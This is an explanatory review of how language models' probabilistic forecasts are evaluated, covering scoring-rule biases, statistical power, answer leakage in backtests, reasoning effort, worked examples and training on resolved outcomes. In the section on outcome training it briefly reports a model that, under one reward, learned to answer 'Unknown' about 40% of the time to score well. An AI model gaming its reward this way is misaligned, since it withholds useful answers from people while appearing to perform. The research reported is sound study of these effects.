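Here $\bar{p}$ is the average forecast and $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happened, about 26%. The first term was close to zero for the original questions and about $0.14^2 = 0.02$ for the reversed ones. This difference accounts for about a third of the 0.059 increase, and the rest came from forecasts that followed the outcomes less closely. Low guesses can't explain all of the basic prompt's success either, because the best constant forecast on these questions would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 clearly had some information about the events, but it is much less clear that the basic prompt made better use of it than the other methods did.

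Reasoning doesn't push every model in the same direction. In the tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, the chain-of-thought prompt lowered the average forecast.

### The weighted Brier score has a bias of its own

Pratt and colleagues tried to correct for the excess of "No" outcomes with a weighted Brier score. It averages the score on events that happened and the score on events that didn't, and gives the two groups equal weight however many questions each contains:

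$$WBS = \frac{1}{2}\,\underset{\text{happened}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(1-p)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,\underset{\text{didn't}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;p^2$$

This put the human market first and base rates last. It also moved the crowd of personas from second-worst to best among the model's methods.

However, the weighted score can also reward forecasters who know nothing. Suppose 25 of 100 events happen, and a forecaster gives the same probability for all of them:

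| Constant forecast | Brier score | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.190 | 0.340 |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| 35% | 0.1975 | 0.2725 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Only a quarter of the events happen, so always forecasting 20% gets a slightly better ordinary score than always forecasting 35%. The weighted score is much better for 35%, and better still for 50%, even though both are further from the true share.

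Informed forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate. If a share $b$ of the events happen and a forecaster believes that one of them has probability $q$, the answer with the best expected weighted score is

$$p^* = \frac{q(1-b)}{q(1-b) + (1-q)b}.$$

Unlike the ordinary Brier score, the weighted score doesn't reward honest probabilities. With $b = 0.25$, someone who believes 10% gets the best expected weighted score by saying 25%, and someone who believes 50% should say 75%. A prompt that raises every number can therefore win on the weighted score without improving the forecasting, just as one that lowers every number can win on the ordinary score. The human market's first place is also weak evidence of better forecasting, because its average forecast was 33%, compared with 25% for the basic prompt.

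Choosing equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions has much the same effect. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, a betting site, ended in "No". Forecasting 17% every time would score 0.14 on those markets, slightly better than the 0.149 that human crowds scored on the different questions used by Halawi and colleagues. Ye and colleagues therefore selected 106 "Yes" and 110 "No" markets. This stops a model from scoring well just by guessing low, but it also penalises a model that has correctly learned that most such markets end in "No".

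It seems better to keep the ordinary score and report how a constant forecast would have done. Li, Li and Cong (2026) do this for six models on Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. On questions that resolved after the models' training, a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "Yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring 0.183 to 0.192, and a small Qwen model did worse, scoring 0.234. The constant forecast has a slight unfair advantage because nobody knows the exact share beforehand.

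They also split each score into three parts, a method known as the Murphy decomposition:

$$BS = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Researchers first group the forecasts by stated probability, as they do for expected calibration error. Reliability is the same error with each gap between stated probability and observed frequency squared, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency $b$, so it measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is $b(1-b)$, which depends only on the questions.

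In the example above, the constant 20% forecast scores 0.0025 − 0 + 0.1875 and the constant 35% forecast scores 0.01 − 0 + 0.1875. Both have zero resolution, as any constant forecast does. If a prompt lowers the Brier score only by improving reliability, a user could get the same benefit by adjusting the model's numbers afterwards. Better judgement about particular events should raise resolution.

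### Too few questions

A difference between two prompts can also be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions an experiment needs. For paired differences it simplifies to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference the researchers want to detect and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The two $z$ values depend on how much error the researchers will accept. They are 1.96 for the usual 5% test and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). The chain-of-thought differences in Study 1 by Schoenegger and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.128, so for a change of 0.01

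$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.128^2}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}285.$$

Detecting a true gain of 0.01 reliably would take 1,285 independent pairs of forecasts. With one model and 100 questions, the chance of detecting it is only about 12%, and the smallest gain that the experiment could detect reliably is 0.036. Even if all of the roughly 390 pairs in Study 1 had been independent, the chance would have been about one in three. An estimate would have had to exceed 0.0127 to count as significant, so a true gain of 0.01 could reach significance only when luck exaggerated it. This may be one reason why promising prompts from Study 1 helped so little in Study 2.

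The pairs weren't independent, because four models answered the same questions and a single outcome can move all four scores together. If there are $m$ models and $n$ questions, and the paired differences for different models on the same question have correlation $\rho$, the data are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. For 100 questions:

| Correlation between models | Four models | Upper limit, however many models |
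|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | none |
| 0.1 | 308 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 211 | 333 |
| 0.6 | 143 | 167 |

Li, Li and Cong found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' squared errors on events that happened after the models were trained. The correlation between the changes a prompt causes in different models' scores is probably lower, because subtracting the control score removes much of the effect of a question's difficulty. But it would have to be below about 0.08 for 100 questions to provide the equivalent of 1,285 independent pairs, even with an unlimited number of models.

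Related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for the fact that its 9,622 questions were about only 588 passages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from forecasting. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner had about an even chance of doing very well on all of them. If researchers compare dozens of prompts on such questions, the top one may just be a prompt that produced confident forecasts and happened to be right.

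Asking a model the same question several times averages out the randomness in its answers, but the benefit is limited because the outcome is still a single event. Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies. Miller advises against doing this to reduce randomness, because it can change the average score or make scores vary more from question to question.

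The larger study by Li, Li and Cong used about 1,500 questions. That was enough for a difference of 0.009 between two versions of Claude Opus to be statistically significant (the newer one was worse), but not for a difference of 0.004 between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

### Answers that leak into the test

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

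One way is by drawing out knowledge of events after the model's published cutoff date, which is only a rough guide to what its training data covers. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it knew of no specific meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a sentence added to the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

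The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way.

Search results are a bigger problem. Researchers commonly tell a search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 390 resolved questions. Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a 2017 missile database whose owners had kept updating it and a 2016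 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to a model for 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answer (lower is better). That improvement is more than ten times the apparent effect of a chain-of-thought prompt.

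Leaked answers can distort a comparison of prompts even when every prompt gets the same questions, because some prompts may make it easier for the model to use the leak. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 questions, some resolved before all of the models' cutoffs and some after. Chain-of-thought prompts made forecasts worse on the old questions and better on the new ones. The suggested explanation is that a model asked for an immediate answer can retrieve an outcome it remembers, and that writing out reasoning disrupts this. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used only the old questions would have wrongly concluded that chain-of-thought prompts make forecasting worse.

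The old questions were only slightly easier for human forecasters, who scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the new ones, but the models averaged 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new. Instructing the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 still left 52% of the gap between old and new questions.

Outcomes leaked into the training data could also make a useless prompt look good. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-4 about events of 2022, after its stated cutoff of September 2021. Its answers were significantly more accurate when they asked for a story set in the future, in which characters look back on the events, than when they asked for a prediction directly. They thought storytelling helped the model combine information from its training. Alternatively, its training data may have included some reports from 2022, and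 the request for fiction may have made it more likely to repeat them.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tried a similar story prompt on questions from after the models' cutoffs, and gave the models the same news articles under both prompts. Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story. The score of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, worsened from 0.1352 to 0.1985. This is a good reason not to use story prompts for real forecasts, but it doesn't prove that leaked answers caused the earlier success, because the models, questions and stories were all different.

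Even a faint memory of the outcome can matter. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the right answer:

$$p = (1-w)\,p_{\text{honest}} + w\,o$$

The error is multiplied by $1-w$, so the Brier score is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. A model that moves its forecast halfway to the true outcome therefore gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. If a prompt helps a model recall enough to move 2.5% of the way, for example from 60% to 61% on an event that happened, an average score of 0.216 would improve by about 0.011. That is the entire apparent gain from chain-of-thought in Study 1. Leakage probably doesn't explain that gain, given the study's precautions, but it easily could explain a similar one in a less careful study.

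Zhang and Stadie also measured the effect of leaks by planting them in training data. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, including news-style documents about the test questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

The usual way to look for leaks is to check whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because models also have more legitimate knowledge of the period around their cutoff. They applied a version of it to five leading models, using only events from after each model's cutoff, so no leak was possible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which the check would treat as a sign of contamination.

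### A test that would avoid these problems

The method Tao, Li and Fan (2026) used in *ForecastGym* is probably the best starting point. They collected 150 questions that were still open in September 2026, with at most one per real-world event, and tested models released before then. Every two days until shortly before each event, they saved what four search services returned. After the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to the models, hiding any that showed the betting market's price. The models couldn't have seen the outcomes in training, and the saved pages couldn't change.

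Saving the search results also matters because search strongly affects the score. Switching search services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043. If two prompts led a model to run different searches, the difference in searches could easily hide the effect of the prompts. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, the date-filtered results from one service came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions they checked.

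Tao and colleagues varied the model, its memory and the search service one at a time. A test of prompts would keep those fixed and vary only the prompt. Researchers would write the control, few-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompts and publish their planned analysis before the questions opened. They would ask each question in its original and reversed forms and average the two implied probabilities, which would cancel a tendency to give low probabilities to whatever the question describes. The average could still be wrong; for PaLM 2, it would have been about 32%, while about 26% of the events happened.

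They would then calculate the paired difference in Brier score for each question, average it over models and repeated answers, and base the standard error on the number of questions. They would also report resolution and the score of a constant forecast. They could use half of the questions to estimate a correction for each prompt's general tendency to forecast too high or too low, then apply it to the other half. If a prompt's advantage disappeared after this correction, the prompt had only shifted the probabilities.

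To detect a change of 0.01, the test would need about 1,285 questions, or about 2,200 if the researchers compared ten prompts with the control and divided the 5% threshold by ten. Tao and colleagues could score 144 of their questions, so even 1,285 would take about nine batches of that size. Spreading the batches over a year or more would also prevent any single election or crisis from deciding the result. But the questions in *ForecastGym* all close within two weeks, and a prompt that helps with those might not help with forecasts a year ahead.

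## Does more built-in reasoning improve forecasts?

More built-in reasoning seems to help up to a point. In two tests on real future events, search agents did worse at low effort settings, and in one test their forecasts stopped improving before the highest setting. In tests on estimating existing quantities, extra effort helped some models but not others. Training a model on the outcomes of past questions has produced large gains, at least in small models.

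### What the effort setting changes

Reasoning effort, unlike a step-by-step instruction, is set outside the prompt. It affects how long a reasoning model reasons before it answers, but not what it reasons about. A prompt can specify a method, such as starting from a historical frequency, and a user can run the model at high effort with such a prompt.

Some developers offer named levels of reasoning effort, usually low, medium and high, but one company's "high" may be very different from another's. Others let the user set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A limit that is too low can stop the model before it reaches an answer. If a model can search the web, a higher setting may also lead to more searches, so better forecasts at high effort may come from better information rather than better reasoning.

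### Estimating numbers that already exist

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models at up to three levels of reasoning effort on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each question, the model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value, so an estimate of 30 for a true value of 40 has an error of 25%.

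| Model | Median error (low / medium / high effort) | No valid answer (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% / 22.9% / 22.9% | 1.8% / 1.5% / 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% / 88.6% / 82.4% | 11.5% / 11.5% / 10.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% / 39.0% / 37.3% | 16.8% / 12.0% / 13.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.5% / 69.4% / 63.5% | 33.5% / 21.2% / 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9% / not tested / 20.9% | 21.5% / not tested / 0% |
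| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9% / 25.7% / 24.2% | 88.8% / 14.5% / 0% |

Across all nine models, the size of the error showed almost no tendency to rise or fall as reasoning effort increased (Spearman correlation −0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.32). Claude Opus 4.5's median error stayed near 23% at every effort level. However, GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% to 37.3%, with almost all of the drop between low and medium effort, and OpenAI's two smaller models also improved, by 11 to 13 points.

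The pooled correlation could easily miss improvements like these because it mixes models of very different ability and questions in different units, such as percentages and salaries. Comparing a model's errors on the same question at two effort levels would remove much of that noise, as pairing does for Brier scores.

GPT-5.2 needed medium effort to match GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, so its improvement is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4.1 had a median error of 38.7% and answered every question.

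Missing answers distort some of the other rows. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its 2,000-token limit on thinking. Its 5.9% error at low effort covers only about 45 questions, which were probably easier than average, while its 24.2% error at high effort covers all 400, so the difference doesn't show that more effort made its forecasts worse. If Hobor and colleagues had counted each missing answer as a very large error, DeepSeek's median error at low effort would have been the worst in the experiment, because it failed on more than half of the questions.

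Gemini 3 Pro has the same problem to a lesser degree. GPT-5.2 answered slightly more questions at higher effort, so skipping hard questions probably doesn't explain its improvement. A fair comparison would use only the questions a model answered at every effort level and report missing answers separately.

The 95% intervals were far too narrow. They contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. More effort made them somewhat wider but didn't significantly increase how often they contained the true value. A statistical correction called conformal prediction worked much better. On 30% of the questions, Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the model's interval and found the value that about 95% of these ratios stayed below. On the remaining questions, they multiplied each interval's width by that value and extended the new interval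 that far on either side of the estimate. The new intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in most cases.

The ratio was typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues' formula applies it on both sides, so the new intervals were about 4 to 10 times as wide, although the paper describes them as 2 to 5 times as wide.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had already found in *OpenEstimate* that changing o4-mini's reasoning effort had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration when it estimated 178 statistics about health, salaries and company finances. The models had plenty of room to improve, since their estimates were generally no more accurate than averaging the data from about five randomly chosen people, jobs or companies in the relevant group.

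These questions are all about existing quantities rather than future events, so luck doesn't affect the answers and errors are easier to measure. But the models had no search tool in these comparisons, and extra effort may help more when a forecaster has fresh evidence to find and weigh.

### Forecasting events that haven't happened

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. They compared two agents, programs that let a model take several steps, such as web searches, before it answers. The plain agent, which searches, discusses the evidence and states a probability, had a much worse Brier score at low effort than at medium or high. The other agent, AuditForecast, had better scores at all three levels, and its scores varied less between them.

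AuditForecast has the model follow a fixed procedure. The model first calculates a base probability $p_0$, using a quantitative model if one suits the question. It then searches for factors that the base probability leaves out and merges any that have the same cause. Each remaining factor gets a multiplier $LR_i$, which is above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The last step is arithmetic:

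$$o = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times LR_1 \times \dots \times LR_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above \$300 on 19 May. They were at \$296.71 overnight, and their usual daily movement implied a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The model multiplied these odds by 0.85 for a weak overnight market, 0.78 for the shares' recent failures to stay above \$300, and 1.12 for strong company results, which gave final odds of 0.229, or a probability of about 19%. Three "deep research" agents, which make longer and more expensive searches, gave 75%, 45% and 43%. The shares closed below \$300, but one outcome is very little evidence of which agent is better.

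A larger test at medium effort included 562 Polymarket questions. AuditForecast scored 0.123 and the plain agent 0.134.

AuditForecast is mostly a long prompt with a required output format, so it is some evidence that a reasoning prompt can improve forecasts. It resembles the Bayesian Reasoning prompt that made forecasts worse in Study 1, but it may work better because the model can now find new evidence, do the arithmetic with code, and check that it isn't counting one consideration twice. When Cao and colleagues removed that check, the average number of factors rose from 1.1 to 2.6 and the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104 on the events where the check had merged related factors. This probably involved only about 16 events, but it fits the suspicion that double counting made the earlier prompt's forecasts worse.

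The procedure may also explain why AuditForecast depended less on effort, since it gives the model a plan that the plain agent has to work out for itself. However, 90 questions is a small sample. If the paired differences varied as much as they did for chain-of-thought in Study 1, a sample of 90 independent questions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.038 or more.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning effort with GPT-5.5. Its program replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time, while an agent forecast 330 events and updated its forecasts. The questions were open-ended, so the agent had to think of possible answers as well as give them probabilities. Across five effort levels, accuracy improved up to "high", with no further gain at "xhigh". The probability scores followed a similar pattern.

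At high effort, the agent also used its search and file tools much more than at lower levels, and its accuracy depended heavily on information. With effort fixed at xhigh, its most likely answer was right for 24.8% of the questions when it received each day's news and for 17.9% when it received no new articles. Researchers would have to supply the same articles at every effort level to find out how much of the benefit comes from reasoning.

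Goel and colleagues also found that a long forecasting process can reduce accuracy. When they asked GPT-5.5 each question from scratch, one day before it resolved, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%. The agent in the simulation had access to the same news by then, but also to months of its own earlier forecasts and notes. In the records of several models' work, Goel and colleagues saw cases where a model became overconfident because it treated its old notes as established facts.

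### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

Longer reasoning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. The model had to guess whether scientists had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high.

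| Thinking limit | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens | 45.0% (best) |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% (worst) |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The early gain is ten statements, which could be chance. The drop from the best setting to the worst is 28 statements, which is less likely to be chance, although comparing only the best and worst of many settings exaggerates it. The model also overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens.

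With web search, accuracy rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning, but the IPCC prints its confidence rating right after each statement, so the model may have found the answers in its search. The task also differs from forecasting because it measures how certain the model thinks climate scientists are rather than how often its own predictions come true.

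Results on ordinary question answering are mixed. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level. On these questions, moving from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. The comparison leaves out questions that the models got right, where higher confidence would be an improvement. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models become better calibrated as they reason, but that forcing them to reason for longer doesn't necessarily help further.

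The most alarming result on forecasts is probably a scoring error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a betting market. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had a Brier score of 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration. Even if the score is correct, the experiment compared different models rather than one model at different effort levels, so it couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

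The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". Only one of GPT-5.2's 300 confidence numbers was below 50. If it had followed the instruction, it would have been predicting "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the events happened. But its answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it seems that GPT-5.2 often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in "no". If it answered "no" with a confidence of 95 and the event didn't happen, the scoring would treat this as a 95% chance of "yes" and give it a score of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025.

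Nel's other figures support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 gave an answer more than 90% confidence, it was right about 72% of the time. That is still overconfident, but much less so than in Nel's calibration table, where 34% of those events happened.

### What a model can learn from outcomes

Nel's prompt also included the advice that forecasts made with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. A model can't follow that advice reliably without information about how often its 70% forecasts come true. Training on resolved questions can provide that information, but neither a prompt nor a higher effort setting does.

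Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained small models this way. They used other models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, then removed poor questions and ones that gave away their answers, which left about 52,000. During training, the model answers each question several times, with a probability for each answer. A program scores the answers against what happened, and training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely. Lucky guesses are sometimes rewarded, but sound reasoning should be rewarded more often over tens of thousands of questions, while three examples in a prompt are too few to average out luck.

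The choice of reward determines what the model learns. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that higher is better. An answer with stated probability $q$ scores $2q-q^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is $c$, the expected score is

$$c(2q-q^2)-(1-c)q^2 = 2cq-q^2.$$

Like the ordinary Brier score, this rewards an honest probability, because the expected score is highest when $q=c$. But that score is only $c^2$, which is 0.01 for a guess with a 10% chance of being right. The model scores almost as well by answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero, and a model trained on this reward did so about 40% of the time. When only right answers are rewarded, the stated probability doesn't affect the reward. A model trained that way was so poorly calibrated that it scored below zero, worse than if it had given every answer a probability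 of zero.

Chandak and colleagues got the best results when they added one point to the adapted Brier score for each right answer. A guess that has a 10% chance of being right, and is stated at 10% confidence, then earns 0.11 points on average. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The trained model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and scored better on probability forecasts than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on general knowledge and science questions.

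Outcome training can fail too. Training on questions that leaked their answers made the model worse at forecasting, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of forecasting systems, describes another project in which a standard training method pushed 39% of predictions to 0% or 100%.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

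By spring 2026, the best agents could beat market prices on some questions that resolved within days. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, did better than AI systems in older comparisons, but newer systems may have caught up by late 2026.

Cao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on how models compare with markets. These are the Brier scores for GPT-5.4 at medium effort in April and May 2026, beside the scores for the market's probability when the agent made its forecast.

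| Questions | Market price | Plain agent | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: stocks | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Polymarket: cryptocurrency | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| Polymarket: sports | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| Polymarket: all | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| Kalshi: all | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.087 |

On Polymarket, the advantage comes from questions about share and cryptocurrency prices, where a standard formula provides a good starting point. On sports questions, neither the market nor the agents beat a constant forecast of 50%. The results are also less certain than the number of questions suggests, because one day's news can decide many of the stock questions at once, as happened on 22 April when shares rallied broadly on hopes of an Iran ceasefire.

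In the comparison by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5's forecasts were better than Polymarket's on the Super Bowl and the Portuguese presidential run-off, but clearly worse on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election.

accelxr gives scores on *ForecastBench* of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best single model. A more elaborate system, the AIA Forecaster, reached 0.108. Its difference from the superforecasters wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), but that doesn't show that the two were equally good. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025, every one of the 10 professional forecasters ranked above all 96 bots.

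An AI forecast can be useful even when it is less accurate than the human one. On a set of heavily traded markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), but a combination of the two scored 0.106.

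## In which forecasting tasks do worked examples help?

Worked examples help most when they closely resemble the case to be forecast. In forecasts of numerical series, adding one past case of the same kind cut the error of 12 of 16 models by 11% to 56%, though the leading models of 2025 gained little or nothing. In forecasts of political events, records of past events with the same participants raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points. These results give little reason to expect a few unrelated examples to help.

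An example can supply an output format ("Forecast: 40%"), relevant data (the outcome of a similar case) or a method of reasoning (a worked argument from a historical frequency to a probability). Many examples supply more than one of these, so simply comparing prompts with and without examples can't show which one affected the forecasts.

Some worked examples can teach a model the answer format but little about where the series will go. One prompt in *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) contains two solved cases in which values near 1,061 lead to a next value of 1,025.9, but the series to be forecast has values of about 2.2.

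### Numerical series accompanied by text

The best evidence for worked examples comes from *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025). It used Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks in which the model needs a short text as well as the past numbers. In one task, the numbers are a city's electricity consumption, and the text describes a heat wave that will raise consumption to four times its usual level for two hours. In another, a traffic sensor has been drifting upwards by a fixed amount every hour, and the text gives the time of its repair.

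The control prompt contains the text, the past values and the times to forecast. The prompt with an example, which Ashok and colleagues call IC-DP, adds one solved task of the same type, with its own text, past values and the values that followed. For the sensor task, the example is another sensor with the same kind of fault but a different rate of drift.

Each model produced 25 forecasts per task, which together form a probability distribution. The score for a single future value is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

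$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(y)-\mathbb{1}(y\ge x)\right]^2dy$$

Here $F(y)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $y$, and $x$ is the actual value. For each threshold $y$, the squared term is the Brier score of the forecast "the value will be at most $y$", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. If all 25 forecasts are 10 and the actual value is 12, the score is 2, the ordinary error. The benchmark's own score, RCRPS, gives equal weight to the part of the forecast that the text affects and the part it doesn't:

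$$\mathrm{RCRPS}=\alpha\left[\tfrac12\,\underset{\text{affected}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\mathrm{CRPS}+\tfrac12\,\underset{\text{unaffected}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\mathrm{CRPS}+10\,V\right]$$

$V$ is a penalty for breaking a limit stated in the text, such as a maximum value, and $\alpha$ puts tasks with different units on a common scale. Lower scores are better. The table's last column is for a prompt that asks for an explanation before the forecast.

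| Model | Text withheld | Control prompt | One solved example | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.401 | 0.264 | 0.404 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.551 | 0.247 | 0.270 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.607 | 0.397 | 0.245 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.686 | 0.173 | 0.129 | 0.175 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 0.260 | 0.272 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

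The example improved the scores of 14 of the 16 models. The largest gain was for a very small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose score fell from 0.616 to 0.273. GPT-4o's score also fell by almost half, from 0.317 to 0.164. GPT-5.2 improved by 4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score didn't change, and Qwen2.5 14B's got 9% worse.

GPT-4o's gain came entirely from tasks where the text affects the whole forecast. Its average score on those tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.192 (lower is better), while its forecasts became slightly worse on tasks where the text affects only a few hours or days. Part of the gain came from obeying stated limits, since its penalty for breaking them fell from 0.455 to 0.004. Obeying limits can't fully explain every model's gain, because GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.513 to 0.297 on the same tasks even though it already almost never broke the limits.

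Qwen2.5 14B had the opposite problem. With the example, its error fell from 0.162 to 0.099 on the affected part of forecasts that the text only partly affects, but its penalty for breaking limits rose from 0.039 to 0.455. So the example seems to have taught it something useful about some tasks and confused it about others. (The published breakdown is less reliable for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude. Their penalties with an example are identical to their penalties with no text at all, down to the margin of error, which looks like a copying mistake.)

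These examples probably supply both data and a method. In the sensor task, the two sensors drift at different rates, so copying numbers from the example wouldn't work. The model has to infer that the values drop back after a repair, then calculate the size of the drop for the new case. But in one version of the heat-wave task, both the example and the new case involve four times the usual consumption for two hours, so the example nearly gives the answer.

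Ashok and colleagues showed that a closely matched example can help a lot, but they didn't test an example from a different type of task. Without that control, their experiment can't show how much of the gain came merely from seeing a completed forecast in the right format, or how close the match has to be.

### Explaining the effect without improving the forecast

The prompt in the last column of the table is close to a chain-of-thought prompt. It tells the model to state how each piece of the text affects the forecast before giving the numbers. The workshop version of *Beyond Naïve Prompting* called this method ReDP, and the current version calls it FxDP. The method is meant to let researchers judge the reasoning separately from the forecast. It had a negligible effect on accuracy, with no score changing by more than 0.007 for any of the 11 models tested.

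To evaluate the explanations, Ashok and colleagues wrote down the correct effect for each task, such as "four times the usual value at 12:00 and 13:00", and had five people check each one. Three language models then assessed whether each explanation contained the key points. On a sample of 60 explanations, each model's verdict matched the majority verdict of human raters at least 91% of the time.

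Ashok and colleagues also checked whether having the text at least halved the model's error on the affected part of the forecast. The best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a correct explanation and achieved that reduction in 75% of tasks. In another 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model and the size of improvement required, the explanation was correct but the forecast didn't improve enough, which they call the "Execution Gap". The smallest models more often failed at the explanation itself.

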